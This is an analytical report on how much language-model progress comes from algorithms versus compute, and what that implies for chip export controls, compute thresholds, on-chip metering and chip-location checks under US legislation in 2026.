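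Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how much algorithms have improved. They gathered results for about 230 language models on three standard collections of English text. The results measure each model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next word. They began with a formula that links loss to the size of a model and of its training data:

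*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens of training text. The other letters are constants, including *E*, the error that no model can remove. A training run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and token count for more by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated that percentage from the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

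Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. The total also depends heavily on the rate. Halving every 14.3 months for nine years would give a gain of about 190, while halving every 4.5 months would give 17 million. Training runs also grew about a millionfold over the same period. Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to that growth and the rest to algorithms.

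Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that developers' own choices may distort the estimate. A laboratory with unusually good algorithms might decide that it can win with less data, or it might also have the most data. Ho and colleagues' method can't separate a laboratory's skill from the size of its models. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' data gave 0.04, which suggests that this problem matters. They divide by β to get their rate of progress, so the rate could be nine times too high.

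Dividing the rate by nine can't be literally right, because it would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, and direct tests of the Transformer alone show a larger gain. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass and doesn't know the direction of the bias. In the simulations, a true improvement of 45 percent a year was measured as 16.5 percent if better laboratories used more data and as 93 percent if they used less.

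### Small experiments find less than a tenfold gain

Gundlach and colleagues avoided the problem by training models themselves. They changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the methods for representing word order and for keeping the model's internal numbers within a stable range, and the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training.

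Most of the algorithmic changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a model 21.7 times as efficient as a standard model from before 2017, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Some of the changes presumably fix the same weakness, so a developer who has already made one gains less from the next.

For improvements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, other researchers' estimates suggest a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total that small experiments can explain to about 76. Ho and colleagues' figure is roughly 290 times larger.

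### Why the Transformer gains more at larger scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale-dependent improvements, whose benefit grows with the compute of the training run. The most important is the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Most leading language models before it were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one word at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. A Transformer can look back directly at every earlier word, and in training it processes a whole passage at once, which suits accelerators.

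Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017's notable models.

The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute *C*, so that it is proportional to 1/*C*^*a*, and that the exponent *a* is larger for the Transformer. The compute-equivalent gain from switching is then:

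gain = constant × *C*^(*a*ₜ/*a*ₗ − 1)

Here *a*ₜ is the Transformer's exponent and *a*ₗ is the LSTM's. With invented exponents of 0.10 and 0.07, the gain would grow about 2.7-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

The same exponents imply that a better algorithm can put a developer with fewer chips further behind. An LSTM developer with a tenth of a rival's compute would have a removable loss about 17 percent higher than the rival's. If both switched to Transformers, both would have better models, but the difference would grow to 26 percent.

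### Chinchilla and the balance between size and data

The other scale-dependent improvement was DeepMind's 2022 discovery that many models were too large for their training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan had advised putting most extra compute into larger models. DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Its Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a similar amount of training compute, it beat DeepMind's Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much training text.

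In Ho and colleagues' formula, Gopher made *A*/*N*^α small but left *B*/*D*^β large. Ho and colleagues estimate that the better balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the size of leading models. The saving is much smaller for small models, because the two recipes roughly agree at that size. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small models in his experiments. A developer with few chips would have had trouble noticing the mistake, but would also have lost little by making it.

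Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about the size of a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, they credit the move from LSTMs to Transformers with a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla balance with 3.7-fold and everything else with 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they use a logarithmic scale to compare them, and on that scale the Transformer and Chinchilla together make up 88 percent of the total.

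### How far can small models be trusted?

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The 352-fold figure therefore depends on a straight line continuing far beyond the last measurement, where a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction, the Transformer and Chinchilla still made up most of the gain, though the exact multiples are less certain.

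The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the one in these experiments. Nobody trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP in 2023, so the 352-fold gain compares real models with an alternative that no developer would have considered.

This matters for anyone who expects algorithms to keep improving at the historical rate. The efficiency of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers seems to grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers. Some of what looked like a series of new inventions was one invention, the Transformer, producing larger gains as training runs got bigger. If a shortage had stopped those runs from growing, much of that progress would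 have stopped too.

Data on published models don't yet show how much of the progress depends on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but has too few starting points at different scales to test this dependence. Sanderson and colleagues ran a small test with two versions of a GPT-2-style model. This table gives the compute-equivalent gain from each change, where a number below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

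| Change | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (keeps internal numbers in a stable range) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of words) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when answering users) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some earlier words) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

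Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the first three rows help at any scale and that the last two need large models. The results only partly support this. Multi-query and sparse attention went from harmful to roughly neutral in the larger model, but two sizes are too few to tell whether they would help at larger scales. The combined gain in the third row halved when the model doubled in size, whereas an improvement that works equally well at every scale would be expected to keep its gain. The researchers also stopped each run after 50,000 training steps, while a full run takes about 600,000.

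Mixtures of experts saved DeepSeek-V3 most of the compute it would otherwise have needed. Sanderson and colleagues think they help mainly in very large models, while Gundlach and colleagues treat their benefit as constant, but neither group tested them.

### Inventing a method can be cheap

Inventing an algorithm whose benefits depend on scale doesn't always require a huge cluster. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight GPUs. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 35 percent of its peak speed could do that in 32 hours.

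Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. About half took no more FLOP than training GPT-2 did in 2019. About half could also have been developed under a limit of eight H100s.

Nine of the 36 took almost no FLOP, because they do the same mathematics faster and needed only a short test. Some still need a lot of hardware briefly. For example, Microsoft researchers tested ZeRO, a way of dividing a model among many chips, on a cluster with a peak speed equal to about 50 H100s.

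These figures are lower bounds on what the researchers spent. Barnett counted only reported experiments, and researchers rarely report the ones that failed. OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 suggests that the unreported part can be very large. Barnett also couldn't include unpublished methods from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose experiments may be much bigger. The count also leaves out later work by other researchers to check that a method still helps in a large model. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would probably have designed smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

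Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a few account for most of the progress. The Transformer could have been developed under either limit, but DeepMind's work on Chinchilla could not, because training the final model alone took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 300 times as much as training GPT-2.

The compute used to develop a typical algorithmic innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, so experiments have become smaller relative to the models they improve. But they are getting harder to run for anyone whose supply of chips has stopped growing. If the 2.5-fold trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

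### Compute and the best models

Mertens and colleagues studied the users of algorithms rather than the inventors. They compared the MMLU-Pro test scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model, they estimated how much of the score came from compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's skill and the model itself. They found that ten times as much compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

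They attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to compute. From Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of their last, the estimated effect of compute was larger than the total improvement in score. Progress shared across developers and OpenAI's own methods added a little, but GPT-4.5 scored lower than its size predicted, which more than cancelled these gains.

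Starting the comparison at Llama 2 makes compute look more important than it was. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, four months after GPT-4, and trained it with about one twenty-seventh of GPT-4's compute. Frontier compute grew much less from GPT-4 onward. The compute estimate for the end point, GPT-4.5, is also doubtful. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. For large closed models, they relied on LifeArchitect.ai's figures, which they describe as very uncertain.

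By Epoch AI's figure, compute grew about 260-fold between the two models instead of 5,000-fold. At Mertens and colleagues' estimated return to compute, that growth would still explain about three-quarters of the improvement. Compute also remained the main factor when they repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures. A more serious limitation is that they left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When they added ten such models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

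The estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as productive is less reliable than it looks. All of the gain appears between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024, with none after that. Among the 122 models from major developers, the estimate is only about 2.2 times, and the data are also consistent with no gain.

Microsoft's estimated lead in efficiency over DeepSeek, 60.5 to 2.3, comes mostly from small models. Among the smaller half of the major developers' models, Microsoft's were about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek's. Among the larger half, the two companies' models differed by a factor of only about 1.3. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and the figures exclude the compute used for those larger models. DeepSeek's estimate is very rough, with a margin of error from about 0.6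 to 8.

### How long catching up takes

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. Researchers with a few GPUs can invent a method, and a developer with a modest cluster can use it to match an older model cheaply. But a developer needs a large training run to get the most from that method and lead the field with it.

Mertens and colleagues give an example of a developer catching up with far less compute. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer that scored 15 percent on their test was Google's Flan-UL2. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with about a fiftieth of the compute. This comparison overstates the saving, because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training it on that model's outputs.

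How quickly better algorithms can make up for a chip shortage depends on how fast they improve, and estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists figures from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to 10-fold for all methods together. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, one for running models and three for training them, and gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

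The table shows how long a developer with a fixed supply of chips would have to wait for better algorithms before it could match a model that a rival trained with two or ten times as much compute.

| Improvement in algorithms | With half the compute | With a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 7.5-fold a year | 4 months | 14 months |

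By then the rival will have moved on, using the same improved algorithms and probably more chips. A developer with less compute can therefore keep reaching old frontiers without ever catching up. The waits would be shorter if its own stock of chips were growing, as most developers' stocks were during the shortages. At the lowest rate of algorithmic progress, which Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest for small runs, even a moderate shortage takes a long time to overcome.

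### Can more researchers replace missing compute?

A company short of chips might also hire more people to think of better algorithms. Whether this works depends on how easily researchers can replace the compute used for experiments. Researchers who plan carefully can run fewer and smaller experiments, but at some point they have to test an idea on a large model.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a laboratory increases its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Above 1, the two replace each other easily, while below 1, each is of limited use without the other. At zero, a laboratory needs them in fixed proportions.

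Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They got 2.58 with one model and −0.10 with another. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the model, the same 27 observations therefore suggest either that researchers can easily replace compute or that they can't replace it at all.

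The two models measure compute differently. The one that gave 2.58 counts FLOP, which became much cheaper relative to staff. The laboratories bought far more FLOP per employee, as one would expect if compute could replace people. The other model counts how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its best AI model. Because the best AI models kept growing, the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they had no good alternative.

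Choosing between them depends partly on whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they all did, a lab could do its research with small experiments, and FLOP would be the right measure. If the most valuable ones depend on scale, researchers need some experiments near the frontier, which get more expensive every year. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the biggest improvements depend on scale, while most of the others carry over.

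The data are too weak to settle the question. Laboratories don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for the same company and year imply that research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's result would hold if their ratio were wrong by a constant factor, but not if the true ratio changed over the decade, which they acknowledge could badly distort their estimate for frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include staff who do no research.

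Other researchers borrow a value or assume one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) starts from an elasticity of 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, quotes an estimate of 0.7 for workers and machinery in American manufacturing. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI automation, where it applies to compute for running AI researchers, not compute for experiments.

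For a company that has lost half its research compute, the choice greatly changes how many researchers it would need to keep inventing at the same pace. The table shows these numbers, assuming compute and researchers were equally important before the loss.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting FLOP | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* | 2 times as many |
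| 0.7 | American manufacturing | 2.7 times as many |
| 0.61 | Tadepalli | 3.6 times as many |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting frontier experiments | No number is enough |

Better statistics on the same four laboratories probably won't resolve this question, because wages, chip prices and the size of models all moved steadily over the same years. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue for testing it directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. They admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

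## What does the record imply for policies that limit chips?

Limiting chips can probably delay a rival by some months. Slowing every developer by a year would take a much larger cut in chip supply than any shortage between 2020 and 2024 caused. The record contains very little evidence about policies that allow chip sales but monitor or license the largest training runs.

A chip shortage is a poor guide to the effects of chip controls because the two reduce supply in different ways. A shortage affects all buyers and gives suppliers a reason to produce more. Demand for H100s, for example, led TSMC to plan more packaging lines. A control affects only chosen buyers and can last as long as a government wants. But governments usually signal a rule before it takes effect, and Gupta and colleagues write that Chinese companies stockpile chips whenever they expect new limits. Buyers can also get around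 a control through smugglers or cloud companies because the chips exist, whereas TSMC had not yet packaged the H100s that buyers lacked during the shortage.

### Delaying a rival

The closest precedent is the US export controls on China, though they were weaker than the policy their supporters want. Chinese companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and rent the best chips abroad until November 2026. The controls probably caused two or three months of capability lag by the end of 2025, but that was the effect of a policy with these loopholes. In 2023 the controls also overlapped with the worldwide H100 shortage, when Chinese companies would have had to wait for chips even without the controls.

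The US also never settled on an aim for the controls. Tang and Tran list three possibilities: capping what Chinese AI can do, slowing its progress, or only shaping the conditions in which it develops. A three-month delay is a failure if the aim was a cap, but a modest success if the aim was to slow progress.

McGuire argues for strict controls because he thinks computing power is America's one big advantage over China, which equals or beats the US in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In late 2025 the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made four million accelerators in 2027, twice his main estimate, it would produce about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. He calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it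 more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

McGuire's figures are strong evidence that Huawei can't replace Nvidia soon. His argument about how chip sales affect AI models is weaker. He expected large H200 sales to help Chinese developers close the gap with American ones. Nvidia delivered roughly 100,000 H200s instead of three million, and the gap narrowed in 2026 anyway.

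### Objections to strict controls

Gupta and colleagues think that limits on hardware are futile. Besides Tencent's success with H20s, they point to the incentives of chip companies, which earn more by designing a chip just below each limit than by leaving the market. When the October 2023 rule covered Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, the company also made a slightly slower RTX 4090D for China, where the market for gaming hardware was worth about $33 billion. Instead of tighter limits, Gupta and colleagues want the US government to identify the uses of AI that threaten public safety and keep up-to-date tests for each. The government would then train its own models on restricted chips to learn what Chinese developers could do with the same hardware.

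Nvidia kept supplying China by redesigning its chips, but a large training run costs nearly three times as much on H20s as on H100s. A control that raises the price that much is futile only if its purpose was to make the run impossible. The testing programme that Gupta and colleagues propose would be useful alongside controls, but American officials would only learn from it how good Chinese models could get, and it wouldn't slow Chinese progress.

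A more serious objection is that controls help China build its own chip industry. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the companies preferred better foreign ones. The government has spent an estimated $150 billion on the industry since 2014. It wanted Chinese factories to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent. CSIS argues that the controls made customers afraid of being cut off, which gave them a motive that subsidies hadn't. Chinese companies made 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking tools sold in China before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

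Market share is misleading here because it also rises when imports fall. Suppose China buys 80 foreign accelerators and 20 Chinese ones. If controls cut the foreign ones to 20, the Chinese share rises from 20 to 50 percent even though China buys no more Chinese chips. CSIS itself thinks the gains in tools probably came from equipment for older kinds of chip, and says the controls have kept Chinese factories from moving beyond 7 nanometres. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of an accelerator it compares to the H20, but together they have about as much computing power as 15,000 H100s.

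It may also be too late to stop China's drive to make its own chips by relaxing the controls. After the US began licensing H200s, Beijing reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of Chinese chips, according to Tang and Tran. So the controls may well have strengthened the drive, but selling China better chips hasn't weakened it. The remaining disagreement is about timing. A government that expects the next few years of AI to matter most may accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now, while one that expects a contest lasting decades may not.

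*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, objects to the way Washington has used the controls. President Trump scrapped his predecessor's worldwide rule on chip exports, then allowed sales of the H200 with a 25 percent tariff while Congress worked on tighter limits. Allies such as the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies make chips and chipmaking tools, can't plan around a policy that changes this often. Chatham House would add compute thresholds, identity checks on cloud customers, and limits on who can use a model and how heavily.

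The H200 episode supports the complaint about bargaining, since the US loosened its limit and Beijing still kept most of the chips out. But erratic policy is a reason to make the controls steadier, and the US hasn't tried controls that are both strict and steady. The proposed layers also depend partly on chip controls, because refusing to rent chips to a Chinese company achieves little if the company can buy the same chips.

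### Slowing every developer

Some proposals would limit compute for everyone, including the leading American companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits on FLOP built into chips, licences to keep chips running and a register of who owns them. The closest precedent is the H100 shortage of 2023 and 2024, which affected OpenAI and Google's cloud customers as well as start-ups. But high demand increased supply during that shortage, whereas a policy would have to hold supply down for years while buyers offered more and more money for chips.

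Suppose governments agreed to halve the sale of new accelerators worldwide for two years. The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so without the agreement it would reach 10.9 times its starting size. New chips would account for 9.9 of that. With half of them, the stock would reach only 5.9 times its starting size. The delay is the time the stock would normally take to make up the difference:

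ln(10.9 / 5.9) / ln(3.3) = 0.51 years, or about six months

The table compares this with other restrictions. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year however few chips there are. That is the extreme case, but Barnett found that many past improvements needed little compute, which makes it more plausible.

| Restriction on new chips | World's stock at the end, compared with no restriction | Delay | Delay if algorithms keep improving |
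|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many for two years | 55% | 6 months | 3 months |
| Half as many permanently | Falls towards 50% | 7 months at most | 3 months at most |
| None for two years | 9% | 24 months | 12 months |
| Stock may only double each year, for five years | 8% | 25 months | 12 months |

Halving chip sales permanently delays developers by no more than seven months, because sales keep growing at the old rate from a lower starting point. To delay AI by years, a policy has to slow that growth and keep doing so. The pandemic and H100 shortages did not do this, and Nvidia's sales to data centres grew through both.

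Even these delays might not affect frontier developers. OpenAI has only a small share of the world's AI compute, so it could keep its supply growing for a while by outbidding other buyers. When H100s were scarce, the largest buyers took most of them. A general cut in chip sales could therefore hurt universities and small developers first and leave the biggest training runs on schedule. Developers who saw the cut coming would also order early, as some did in 2023. A government that wants to slow frontier AI would have to limit both how many chips the world makes and what each large developer can do with its chips.

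### Compute thresholds

No government restricted the size of training runs between 2020 and 2024, so licensing them has no close precedent. The nearest is the October 2022 export rule, under which US officials set a numerical limit and Nvidia designed a chip to stay under it. A threshold for training runs gives developers less reason to stay under it if crossing it only means more paperwork and testing. But it is harder to enforce, because officials can measure a chip's speed before it is exported, while they have to rely on the developer to count a run's FLOP.

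The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The order also covered computing clusters with a peak above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 35 percent of peak speed, such a cluster could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

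Fixed compute thresholds cover more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. They expect about 165 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148).

To get these numbers, they assumed that AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year and that 40 percent of it goes to training released models, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions developers used from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

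The share of compute assumed to go to training may be too high. By Epoch AI's figures, the final training runs of OpenAI's released models took about 7 percent of the company's compute spending in 2024. On the other hand, Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones. The count will rise steeply on almost any assumption, because runs of this size are getting cheap. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, which would cost about $24 million at the rental price of late November 2026.

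Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, so a regulator's workload would stay manageable.

Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, since capable models can fall under the limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026. Already in 2024, DeepSeek-V3 was trained with well under the European threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B was well over it. V3 narrowly beat Llama on a broad test of knowledge, so a rule based on training compute alone would have covered only the weaker model. Distillation makes this worse, because a small training run can draw on the results of a much larger one.

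The growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise compute thresholds, but the compute needed for any particular dangerous ability keeps falling, which is a reason to lower them. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European limit to 10²⁶ and review it regularly, which would keep the number of covered models down but exempt more of the small, capable ones. A threshold that rises with the largest run has the same flaw. Compute thresholds are therefore better at identifying the companies at the frontier than at identifying dangerous models.

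Developers can also avoid detection by splitting their work among clusters. Ansari notes that Europe, the US and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent way to check them. Some experts Tang and Tran consulted thought officials might have to set the limit ten times lower to catch a developer who could divide a job among ten clusters. The lower limit would cover a larger number of ordinary researchers and companies, and cloud providers would have to compare accounts and payments to find customers who are working together.

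The US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, introduced in November 2026, is already low, at about 760 H100s per data centre. If it applies to each data centre separately, a company could rent just under the limit at eleven of them and have enough chips to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in 90 days. Slow connections between the sites would make that much harder.

### Controls built into chips

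Engineers have proposed building some of the checking into the chips. Ansari lists 20 hardware-level ways to monitor AI compute, verify claims about it or enforce limits, and rates how close each is to working. Those that are ready mostly use information that data centres already collect. Cloud providers record which chips each customer uses and for how long. In tests, software could tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers trying to disguise their training runs.

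A meter inside the chip would be harder to fool. In one design, thousands of small circuits on each chip hold an allowance that shrinks with use, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Each circuit takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in and out. This design is easier to protect but could slow the chip down. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined opponent, because engineers built them to find faults and they are accessible through the chip's own software.

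Past locks on Nvidia's chips give some reason to doubt that built-in limits would hold. Nvidia's software lets data-centre chips exchange data directly with each other but blocks gaming cards from doing so. In June 2024 the start-up Tiny Corp. released modified software that removed the block on the RTX 4090, according to Gupta and colleagues. Nvidia also limited cryptocurrency mining on the RTX 3060, but less than a month later it released a test version of its software without the limit. Both locks were in software, and a meter built into the silicon should be harder to remove. Ansari thinks a realistic goal is a chip that shows when someone has tampered with it, like the seals nuclear inspectors use.

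On-chip meters don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough metered chips to come into use. Deployment might go faster. If every new chip had a meter and the world's computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, unmetered chips would provide only 9 percent of it after two years. But those older chips would still have more computing power than the entire stock of late 2025, which was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and a 10²⁶ FLOP training run lasting 90 days takes only about 37,000. A ban on large training runs would therefore have to cover old chips as well.

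### Chip location and the 2026 defence bill

Checking where a chip is located is much easier than checking what it does. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the reply can't arrive faster than the signal travels. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen therefore can't pass for one in Singapore, some 2,600 kilometres away, if the server is in Singapore. Tang and Tran's experts called the precision "coarse but useful", since it leaves doubt near borders but helps inspectors decide where to look.

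A version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips sold abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the department could choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and "periodic" audits. Smugglers could prepare for the audits unless they came without warning. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill text the paper quotes supports this reading. The bill also requires only techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law, which would seem to rule out on-chip meters.

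The chip industry's trade association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But the company already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can indicate which country a customer's chips are in. At the end of November, it said it would require small cloud companies outside the US to use the software.

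In July lawmakers moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The bills gained support in November after news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

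On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills. His was the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and congressional leaders expected to publish the text within days. Congress must still pass the legislation and the president must sign it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools from the Netherlands and Japan, after giving those countries 150 days to adopt matching rules.

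Of the three, the location requirement would most affect China's access to chips, since the US already bars Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips there. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Assuming compute grows 3.3-fold a year, China would have been about four months further behind without them. The requirement would take time to have that effect, because it would apply only to new exports, not to chips already in China.
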